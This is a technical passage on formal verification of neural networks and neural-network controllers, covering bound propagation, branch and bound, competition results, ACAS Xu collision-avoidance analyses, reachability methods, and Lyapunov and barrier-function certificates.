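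In the example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 and 2. This range is sound but too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5, so the verdict is "unknown". For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The method includes this impossible case because interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons receive the same x.

Linear bound propagation keeps that connection. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

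αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN works backwards from it, replacing neurons that raise the output by their upper lines and neurons that lower it by their lower lines, until only the network's inputs remain. In the example, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add them x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1, which is exact and proves the property without trying a single case.

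The lower bound depends on the slopes, because y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. Equal slopes give a bound of 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only −1. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can still be too loose. On the same range of x, the function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises to its maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The best choice of α, 1/4, gives an upper bound of 0.75.

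Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem and bounding each piece. If we split this function at x = 0, both neurons are off on the left half and the output is 0. On the right half, the first neuron is always on and the second neuron's input has a narrower range, so a slope of 1/2 gives the exact maximum of 0.5. For the absolute-value network, the same split makes even interval arithmetic exact. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. The left half gives the same range for y.

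In general, the tool repeatedly computes bounds for each piece, drops the pieces it has proved, searches the others for counterexamples, and splits whatever remains. Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs. For images with thousands of pixels, tools usually split neurons instead, assuming a neuron is on in one piece and off in the other. β-CROWN adds these assumptions to the bound calculation, which runs on many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. Once every neuron in a piece has a fixed state, a linear solver can determine whether the property holds there, though in the worst case the tool has to check every combination of neuron states.

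### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The problem is therefore NP-hard, and probably no method can solve every case quickly. A proposed solution is quick to check by running the network on it.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Write true as 1, false as 0 and "not c" as 1 − c. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, the network computes

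1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if any term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is satisfied. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which is itself NP-hard.

One step of the proof needs a repair. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force each of them close to 0 or 1. The paper's condition for this is that max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) is at most ε, for a small ε. But every x between 0 and 1 meets that condition, and setting all the variables to 1/2 satisfies every clause of every formula. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 instead allows only 0 and 1, so the theorem still holds.

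In practice, the difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons can switch within the input set. If x lies between 0.2 and 1 in the absolute-value network, neither neuron can switch, and intervals give the exact answer. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds settled the rest. One property took 52,080 splits over 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, although the 300 neurons in each network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns.

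### What current verifiers can do

Developers have compared their verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The first edition did not rank them, according to SAIL (2020), a research group that entered a mixed-integer tool and one based on symbolic intervals. The 2025 report lists eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

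α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds and the branch and bound described above, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

| 2026 benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
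|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a learned drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. Every instance for the largest network in the table was solved, but some of those instances change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they contain nonlinearities other than ReLU. The percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the instances. For the transformers and CIFAR-100, they removed instances that plain CROWN-style bounds could prove.

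Two of the benchmarks are relevant to worst-case difficulty. One encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and four tools solved all 100 instances. The other, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more neurons that can switch. This makes the same property harder to prove, so difficulty depends partly on how the weights represent a function.

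Eight of the 13 tools have entries in the competition's count of incorrect results:

- Agate: 955
- NeuralSAT: 94
- nnenum: 58
- SuperSimple: 14
- ACT: 10
- SobolBox: 2
- CORA: 1
- α,β-CROWN: 1

The error count includes missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer reports a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The winner's only error was on SoundnessBench, where some properties have counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard search methods.

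False "verified" results are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a "verified" result reported without a proof can't be checked so easily. The competition organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept "verified" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For instance, they credited SobolBox with 204 "verified" results, although it works by sampling inputs and searching for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "verified" results as unsound.

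The transformer benchmark raises a similar doubt. ACT reported all 200 instances as verified, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose unsound tools. ACT's result could be a real advance, but the competition's scoring can't confirm it. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues set the longer-term goal of making tools produce proofs of their "verified" verdicts.

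### The ACAS Xu networks

The first well-known target for these methods was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Katz and colleagues write that its developers had stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks trained to replace the table needs less than 3 megabytes.

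Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

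Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first is that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. The seventh is that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, which Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove. The eighth is that a network advises only "clear of conflict" or a continued weak left turn in a certain region. Reluplex found a counterexample, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

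The second property shows that a counterexample may indicate a fault in the specification. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

These problems are now routine. The 2026 competition checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools solved all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

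### One decision and a sequence of decisions

Even a complete set of such proofs does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. The third property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching head-on, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for all 42 networks tested. But at those speeds the two aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways before then. If the intruder is dead ahead at the same altitude, the aircraft can still collide even though the network satisfies the property. Whether they do depends on earlier advisories, and Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

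The same gap appears with the cart on its frictionless track. If the network computes u = max(0, −p) − max(0, p), which equals −p, bound propagation easily proves that within a metre of the target the force is at most 1 newton and never points away from the target. But feedback on position alone never settles the cart. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, a cart released at rest one metre from the target leaves the range covered by the proof on its first swing and is more than 3 metres away within 50 seconds. To catch this, a verifier has to pass the bounds on each command through the plant's equations and use the result as the network's next set of inputs.

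## Computing where the closed loop can go

The reachable set of a closed loop contains every state the plant can be in at a given moment, from any allowed start under any allowed disturbance. Computing it exactly is generally impossible. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, note that the safety question is undecidable when the plant is nonlinear, whatever the controller. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, usually one control period at a time.

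### One control period at a time

Forward reachability analysis begins with the set of starting states and goes round the loop:

1. Bound the network's output over all states in the current set.
2. Work out where the plant can go in one control period, under any command within those bounds and any allowed disturbance.
3. Enclose the result in a set with a simple shape.
4. Check the enclosure against the specification.
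5. Take the enclosure as the new current set, and repeat until the time span ends.

If each step is sound, so is the whole analysis, because every enclosure contains everything the loop can reach from the one before.

Clavière and colleagues built such a procedure for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In their test case, an intruder flying at 600 feet per second appears 8,000 feet from an aircraft flying at 700 feet per second, and the two must stay at least 500 feet apart for the next 20 seconds. The controller can only choose among five turn-rate commands, so the procedure pairs each box of states with one command. If the bounds on the network's scores don't determine which of two commands it would choose, the procedure tracks both.

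For each second of flight, the procedure computes two boxes. The larger contains the aircraft's possible relative positions throughout the second, and the smaller contains those at its end. The procedure starts the next second from the smaller box but checks for collisions using the larger one, because a collision could begin and end between two sampling instants. Two aircraft approaching each other at 1,300 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in about 0.8 seconds.

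### How errors grow

An enclosure usually contains some states that the loop cannot reach, and the next step of the computation treats them as reachable. For example, if a plant has one state variable, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and its controller computes u = −0.5x, each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the exact set of reachable states after ten steps is 1/1,024 of its original width.

If the verifier bounds the command first and then discards the link between the command and the state, the computed interval grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. With x between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so adding the two intervals puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the interval is about 58 times its original width and 59,049 times the width of the true set. It grows because the sum includes impossible combinations, such as x = 1 with u = 0.5, when the controller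 actually outputs −0.5 at x = 1.

Some early methods for neural controllers worked roughly like this, according to Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. Their own method keeps the link by bounding the command with linear functions of the state. Suppose the controller above is a network with two ReLU neurons, u = 0.5 max(0, −x) − 0.5 max(0, x). Linear bound propagation over the range from −1 to 1, with both slopes set to 1/2, gives

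−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25

Adding x before taking the extremes puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, and so between −0.75 and 0.75. The computed set now shrinks by a quarter at each step. It is still wider than the true set, but narrow enough to prove that x never leaves its starting range.

Everett and colleagues report that their method, combined with splitting the starting set, gave bounds with one-fifth the excess of the best earlier method and took 1/150 of the computing time. They also ran their method on a system with 270 state variables.

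Splitting helps even without the linear bounds. If we split the range from −1 to 1 into ten equal pieces and apply the crude interval method to each, the next states lie between −0.6 and 0.6, close to the true range of −0.5 to 0.5. Each piece still becomes 50% wider at every step, so the verifier has to keep splitting. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

A verifier can also keep the link across several steps. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish concrete analysis, which encloses the set in a box after every step, from symbolic analysis, which puts several steps into one optimisation problem. In the example, an exact symbolic analysis of ten steps would find x(10) = x(0)/1,024, but it would have to solve a problem containing ten copies of the network.

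Errors accumulate with each step, so a controller that runs at a higher frequency can be harder to verify. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that engineers normally raise the control frequency to improve performance. But in earlier analyses of a learned controller for taxiing aircraft, a higher frequency shrank the region of states that the method could prove safe.

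### Zonotopes and Taylor models

With more than one state variable, the shape of the enclosure matters too. Take the cart on its track with D = 0.1 and the law u = −p − 2v, starting with p between −1 and 1 and v between −0.5 and 0.5. One step of the closed loop is

p(k+1) = 0.995 p(k) + 0.09 v(k)

v(k+1) = −0.1 p(k) + 0.8 v(k)

This loop is stable, and without disturbance the cart is never more than 1.07 metres from the target at a sampling instant. But each step turns the rectangle of possible states into a slanted parallelogram. If the verifier draws a new upright rectangle around it each time, the extra corners add up, which is called the wrapping effect, and the rectangle soon grows by about 3.4 per cent per step. It passes the 3-metre mark at the 33rd step, so the verifier returns "unknown" for a property that holds by a wide margin.

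A zonotope can slant with the set. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and contains all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with each β between −1 and 1

The starting rectangle has its centre at zero and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). A linear step multiplies a zonotope's centre and each of its generators by the matrix. The generators become (0.995, −0.1) and (0.045, 0.4), which describe the parallelogram exactly. The largest possible position is the sum of the absolute values of their first entries, 1.04 metres.

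An unknown disturbing force of up to 0.1 newtons adds a generator at each step, so after ten seconds the zonotope has 102 of them. Tools merge the smallest generators to save time, which enlarges the set slightly. Without merging, the position bound stays below 1.2 metres at every sampling instant, and the cart moves less than 10 centimetres between samples. This proves that the cart stays within the 3 metres its safety specification allows, provided the network computes exactly this law. For any other network, the gap between its upper and lower linear bounds adds more generators.

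Nonlinear plants bend sets as well as slanting them. A Taylor model handles this by describing the state as a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For instance, a robot's sideways speed is its forward speed times sin θ, where θ is its heading. If θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, then

sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + error, with the error between −0.00026 and 0.00026

The polynomial preserves the link between heading and sideways speed, and only the small error interval loses it. For a whole trajectory, the method gives the state as a polynomial in the elapsed time and the starting state. Higher-order polynomials make the error interval smaller but take longer to compute.

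### What the tools can verify

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" that does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for neural controllers, which cover four tools and 12 benchmarks.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose sides can curve. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds from α,β-CROWN, which won the open-loop competition, with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It therefore analyses a slightly different loop, and its verdict on a pendulum benchmark differs from the others'.

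The networks are tiny by the standards of open-loop verification. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified |
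| Navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Cart-pole | verified from a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes. For five seconds, the network must keep its own car at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at its current speed behind the car ahead. All four tools verified this, immrax in 0.12 seconds. The test is not very demanding, because under the benchmark's equations a car that held its speed would also pass. The gap would shrink from 79 metres to about 67 in the worst case, while the required distance is about 52.

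The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 12 state variables. It must be within 6 centimetres of a height of 1 metre at the end of five seconds, from any start within 0.4 of zero in each coordinate of position and velocity. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and needed nearly an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the starting range a hundredfold in each of the six uncertain variables, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. Simulations suggest that the controller works from the full set, so JuliaReach's "unknown" result for that set probably reflects the method's imprecision.

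No tool has solved the full docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft approaching another must, for 40 seconds, keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. The margin is also thin. The highest allowed starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the smallest starting distance is 0.403, so an over-approximation of only 2 per cent is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded on a version with half the range of starting velocities, which leaves a wide margin.

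In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart must balance a pole and hold it almost still between the eighth and tenth seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis must pass through the network 500 times. CORA verified this requirement after reducing the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its original width, which left less than 3 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

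The navigation benchmark compares two ways of training a controller that steers a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One network was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states, so that small changes in the state would have less effect on its output. CORA verified the set-trained network about 180 times faster than the other. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 25 pieces for the set-trained network, compared with 640 for the other. Both networks satisfy the specification, so training on sets made the proof easier but didn't change the result.

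A controller labeled "robust" does not necessarily get a better verdict. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller fails its specification while the "less robust" one passes, but the "more robust" controller's specification sets tighter limits on the pendulum's angles and speeds.

The tools falsified the airplane benchmark in seconds, because the system violates its specification within seven control periods if every uncertain variable starts at its highest value. When a simulation shows a violation, CORA and JuliaReach repeat it with guaranteed error bounds, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation show a violation that never happens.

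Progress has been slow. The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware as the previous year's, and the set of solved problems barely changed (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). JuliaReach did, however, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Two pilots, two verdicts

One ARCH-COMP benchmark, VerticalCAS, is closely related to ACAS Xu. Every second, one of nine small networks selects an advisory for the pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder aircraft in level flight and is descending towards it. The specification requires the vertical separation to stay above 100 feet for ten steps.

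For most advisories, the benchmark allows the pilot three possible accelerations. Two of the tools cannot follow all the resulting combinations, so they check two fixed pilots, one who always picks the middle value and one who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. JuliaReach checks only the first pilot. The verdicts agree wherever the tools ran the same case:

| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle response | Worst response |
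|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

At 22.5 feet per second, the verdict on the same networks depends on how strongly the pilot responds. Suppose the intruder is 129 feet below and the advisories call for an upward acceleration. With the middle response, 7/24 of gravitational acceleration, the separation reaches a minimum of 102.8 feet after two seconds. The gentlest allowed response is a quarter of gravitational acceleration, and the separation then falls to 97.7 feet after three seconds.

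A "verified" result in both columns is still weaker than the original specification, which covers every sequence of allowed accelerations. A pilot who varies the response could trigger a different advisory later, and checking the two fixed strategies would not reveal it.

### Working backwards from a collision

Forward analysis uses computation on every starting state, including the many that are obviously safe. Backward reachability starts from a target set, such as all collisions, and finds the earlier states that lead there.

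With disturbances, the question of which states lead to a target has two answers. Let x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w, with w anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, and let the target be the range from −0.1 to 0.1. Every x between −0.1 and 0.1 lands in the target at the next step for all values of w, so these states form the "must" set. Every x between −0.3 and 0.3 lands in it for at least one value of w, so these form the "may" set. Proving that the system avoids a target requires the "may" set, computed so that any error enlarges it, while proving that the system reaches a target requires the "must" set, computed so that any error shrinks it.

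Networks make backward analysis difficult because they are generally not invertible. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so a zero output does not determine the input. Bak and Tran (2022) avoided this problem in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Each grid cell then produces one command, which they could find by running the network.

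Bak and Tran first covered all possible near mid-air collisions, meaning less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same altitude, with 1,267,200 small sets of states. For each set and each of the five advisories that could have led to it, the equations of flight give the aircraft's positions one second earlier. The method keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have issued that advisory, then repeats the process from those states. If no earlier states remain, that collision cannot happen. If the process reaches states where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the rounded system is unsafe. They then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

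The assumptions favoured the networks: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the intruder. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the collision.

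The open-loop proofs for ACAS Xu left unresolved whether following the networks' advice can lead to a collision, and this result shows that it can. The finding concerns an early prototype, as the paper's title indicates, and doesn't show that the lookup tables that the networks approximate have the same fault.

Random testing would have found some of these collisions but missed important ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulated encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, nearly all with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the altitude difference was shrinking, only about one collision occurred every 14 batches on average. The aircraft was flying no faster than 343 feet per second in any of those collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

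Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the rounded controller, so anyone relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the collision zone in half a second, so a proof for continuous flight would need the larger boxes that Clavière and colleagues use.

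### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC, the strategy by Akinwande and colleagues, runs forward analysis for most of the time span and backward analysis for the last few steps. Proving that the loop reaches its goal requires the forward set to fit inside the goal's "must" set. Proving that it avoids danger requires that no forward set overlap the unsafe states and that the last one also not overlap the "may" sets of those states.

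For the "may" set, a solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the loop could enter the target. These values form a box, and the solver repeats the search inside it with tighter bounds on the network and the plant. On a benchmark in which the network controls the orientation of a rigid body, this made the box about 200 times smaller. For the "must" set, the best of the proposed methods samples points, proposes a box in which every state seems to lead into the target, and accepts the box only if a forward analysis proves that every state does.

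Whether the combination saves time depends on the problem. On a model car with the largest of three networks, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids danger. On the orientation benchmark, the two proofs together took about twice as long as forward analysis alone. On an easy benchmark, with a cart on a spring, the time rose from about 3 seconds to 26. The strategy helps with some hard problems, but size is still a limit. The hardest of these benchmarks has six state variables and runs for ten steps.

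### What a "verified" result covers

A result from any of these tools holds only for one model, one set of starting states and one time span. The cruise-control proof covers a single braking manoeuvre and assumes exact measurements of distance and speed. If the car ahead brakes harder, the proof no longer applies, even if the controller could handle it. The cart-pole proof covers only the reduced starting set, so the rest of the original set remains unverified.

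An unstable loop can meet a safety specification that has a short time limit. With D = 0.1, the law u = −p never settles the cart, but the loop meets the cart's specification because it covers only the first ten seconds. A precise enough verifier would correctly return "verified". If the cart is released at 1 metre with a velocity of 0.5 and left undisturbed, it passes the 3-metre mark after about 40 seconds.

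## Certificates that hold for all time

Reachability analysis follows a loop step by step, so its guarantee ends with the last step computed. A certificate removes this time limit. It is a function of the state, and a verifier checks how its value changes over one step of the loop, from every state in a region. If the next state always lies in the region too, the same condition applies at every later step.

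### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that behaves like the energy of a system with friction. For a closed loop x(k+1) = g(x(k)) with resting state x*, it must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1

V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, so V tends to zero and the state tends to x*. For a continuous-time loop x′ = f(x), the second condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x). Here ∇V is the vector of V's partial derivatives, and the left side is V's rate of change.

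For the cart with the law u = −p − 2v and D = 0.1, the function V = 3p² + 2pv + v² works. It equals 2p² + (p + v)², so it is positive everywhere except at rest on the target. One step of the loop reduces it by

0.219p² + 0.049pv + 0.192v²

which is always at least 6.7 per cent of V. Every start with p between −1 and 1 and v between −0.5 and 0.5 has V of at most 4.25, and any state with V ≤ 4.25 is within 1.46 metres of the target. The cart therefore stays within 1.46 metres at every sampling instant, for ever, whereas the zonotope proof covered ten seconds. A disturbing force of up to 0.1 newtons cannot push V above 4.25 either, although the cart then settles only to within about 22 centimetres of the target. The law u = −p has no Lyapunov function, because its loop does not converge.

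The region needs some care. The cart starting at p = 1 and v = 0.5 leaves the box of starting states on its first step, so a decrease checked only inside that box would say nothing about the second step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, solve this by choosing a box and a threshold ρ, and requiring for every x in the box that

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the fraction κ and the next state is in the box

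A trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ can then never leave the box. All such starting states belong to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the loop converges.

Earlier methods required V to decrease over the whole box and then took the largest set of the form V < ρ that fitted inside it. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) with two state variables, V = x₁² + x₂² and a box where both variables lie between −1 and 1, this certifies the disc of radius 1. The newer condition certifies the whole square, which is 27 per cent larger. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues could not train a controller to meet the older condition.

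A decrease in V outside such a set is weaker evidence. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses the SMT solver dReal to prove the Lyapunov conditions for a learned controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. It also finds numerically that V decreases on a larger set, and infers that the true region of attraction is larger than the proven one. That may be right, but a trajectory can leave the larger set while V is still decreasing, and its behavior after that is unknown.

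### Barrier functions and the braking car

A barrier function proves that the loop stays safe, without proving that it settles anywhere. It is a function h that is negative at every unsafe state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the condition for a continuous-time plant x′ = f(x, u) with controller π as

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some α > 0

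The left side is the rate of change of h. The condition lets h fall, but more slowly as h approaches zero. If a trajectory starts with h = h₀ > 0, then h is at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so the trajectory never becomes unsafe.

The condition for a control barrier function is weaker and does not involve the network. At every state with h ≥ 0, at least one allowed command must satisfy the inequality. This proves that a safe command always exists. A proof about the network must also show that the network chooses one.

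Take a car at distance d from an obstacle, approaching at speed v and braking at a rate u between 0 and a maximum a. Then d′ = −v and v′ = −u. At full braking the car stops after v²/(2a), so a state is safe only if

v² ≤ 2ad

At 20 metres per second with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If it is any closer to the obstacle, no controller can prevent the collision.

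The function h = 2ad − v² is a control barrier function for this car. Its rate of change is −2v(a − u), which is zero under full braking, so at least one allowed command always meets the condition. Distance alone (h = d) would not work because its rate of change is −v regardless of braking, so close to the obstacle no command can meet the condition.

The rank test detects none of this. If u is measured as a fraction of full braking, the determinant of the controllability matrix is a², which is nonzero for any working brake. The matrix has rank 2 both for a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and for one that can brake at only 0.05, yet from 20 metres per second the first needs 40 metres to stop and the second needs 4,000. The actuator's limit determines the safe region, but Kalman's test is derived for inputs with no limit.

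For a network π that controls the brakes, the barrier condition is

2v(a − π(d, v)) ≤ α(2ad − v²)

The network may coast while there is plenty of room, but it must approach full braking as h approaches zero. From the 40-metre mark, a network that never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared would hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, although a safe command was available throughout. A sample-and-hold controller also needs a margin, because at this speed the car travels 2 metres in a 0.1-second delay. The proof depends on the value of a, which a wet road can reduce.

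### Learning a certificate

For most networks nobody can write down a suitable V by hand, so researchers train one, often together with the controller. The usual method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train V and the controller to satisfy the conditions on a finite set of states.
2. Search for a state that violates them.
3. Add any such state to the training set and train again.
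4. When the search finds nothing more, have a sound verifier check the conditions over the whole region.

For the stable cart above, training might begin with V = p² + v². At p = 1 and v = 0, this V rises from 1 to 1.000025 in one step, so that state is a counterexample. With that state in the training set, the next candidate might be V = 3p² + 2pv + v², which has no counterexamples.

Only the last step provides the proof. In some earlier methods, an SMT or mixed-integer solver also searched for counterexamples, and finding none proved that none existed. Yang and colleagues search by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts sampled states in the direction that increases the violation, and they run the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training. Gradient descent takes much less computation, but it can miss violations, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

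The last step also has to cover the whole region. Yang and colleagues found that earlier verification code for a six-variable model of a vertical take-off aircraft had skipped parts of the region. With the code corrected, the earlier training method no longer produced a verifiable controller.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the verifier's bounds instead of individual counterexamples. Their method divides the box into subregions, computes a bound on the worst violation in each, and adjusts the weights to lower those bounds. It splits the subregions that remain unproved and gives the verifier the final list of subregions as a starting point.

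The choice of training points also matters. In a cart-pole experiment in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the region of attraction found filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so almost all random points would have fallen outside it. Li, Zhong and colleagues train V to resemble a function from a theorem by Zubov, which is zero at the resting state and rises to 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. This lets them pick points on both sides of the current estimate of that edge. They report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

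Proofs are also difficult very close to the resting state, where V and its decrease both approach zero and even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail. Li and colleagues therefore exclude a small set around the resting state. Their theorem guarantees that trajectories enter this set and stay in it, but not that they converge to a point. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) criticises such exclusions because they leave asymptotic stability unproved, and describes a way to train V so that the conditions hold throughout the verified region. For most engineering purposes, the exclusion hardly matters if the set is small enough.

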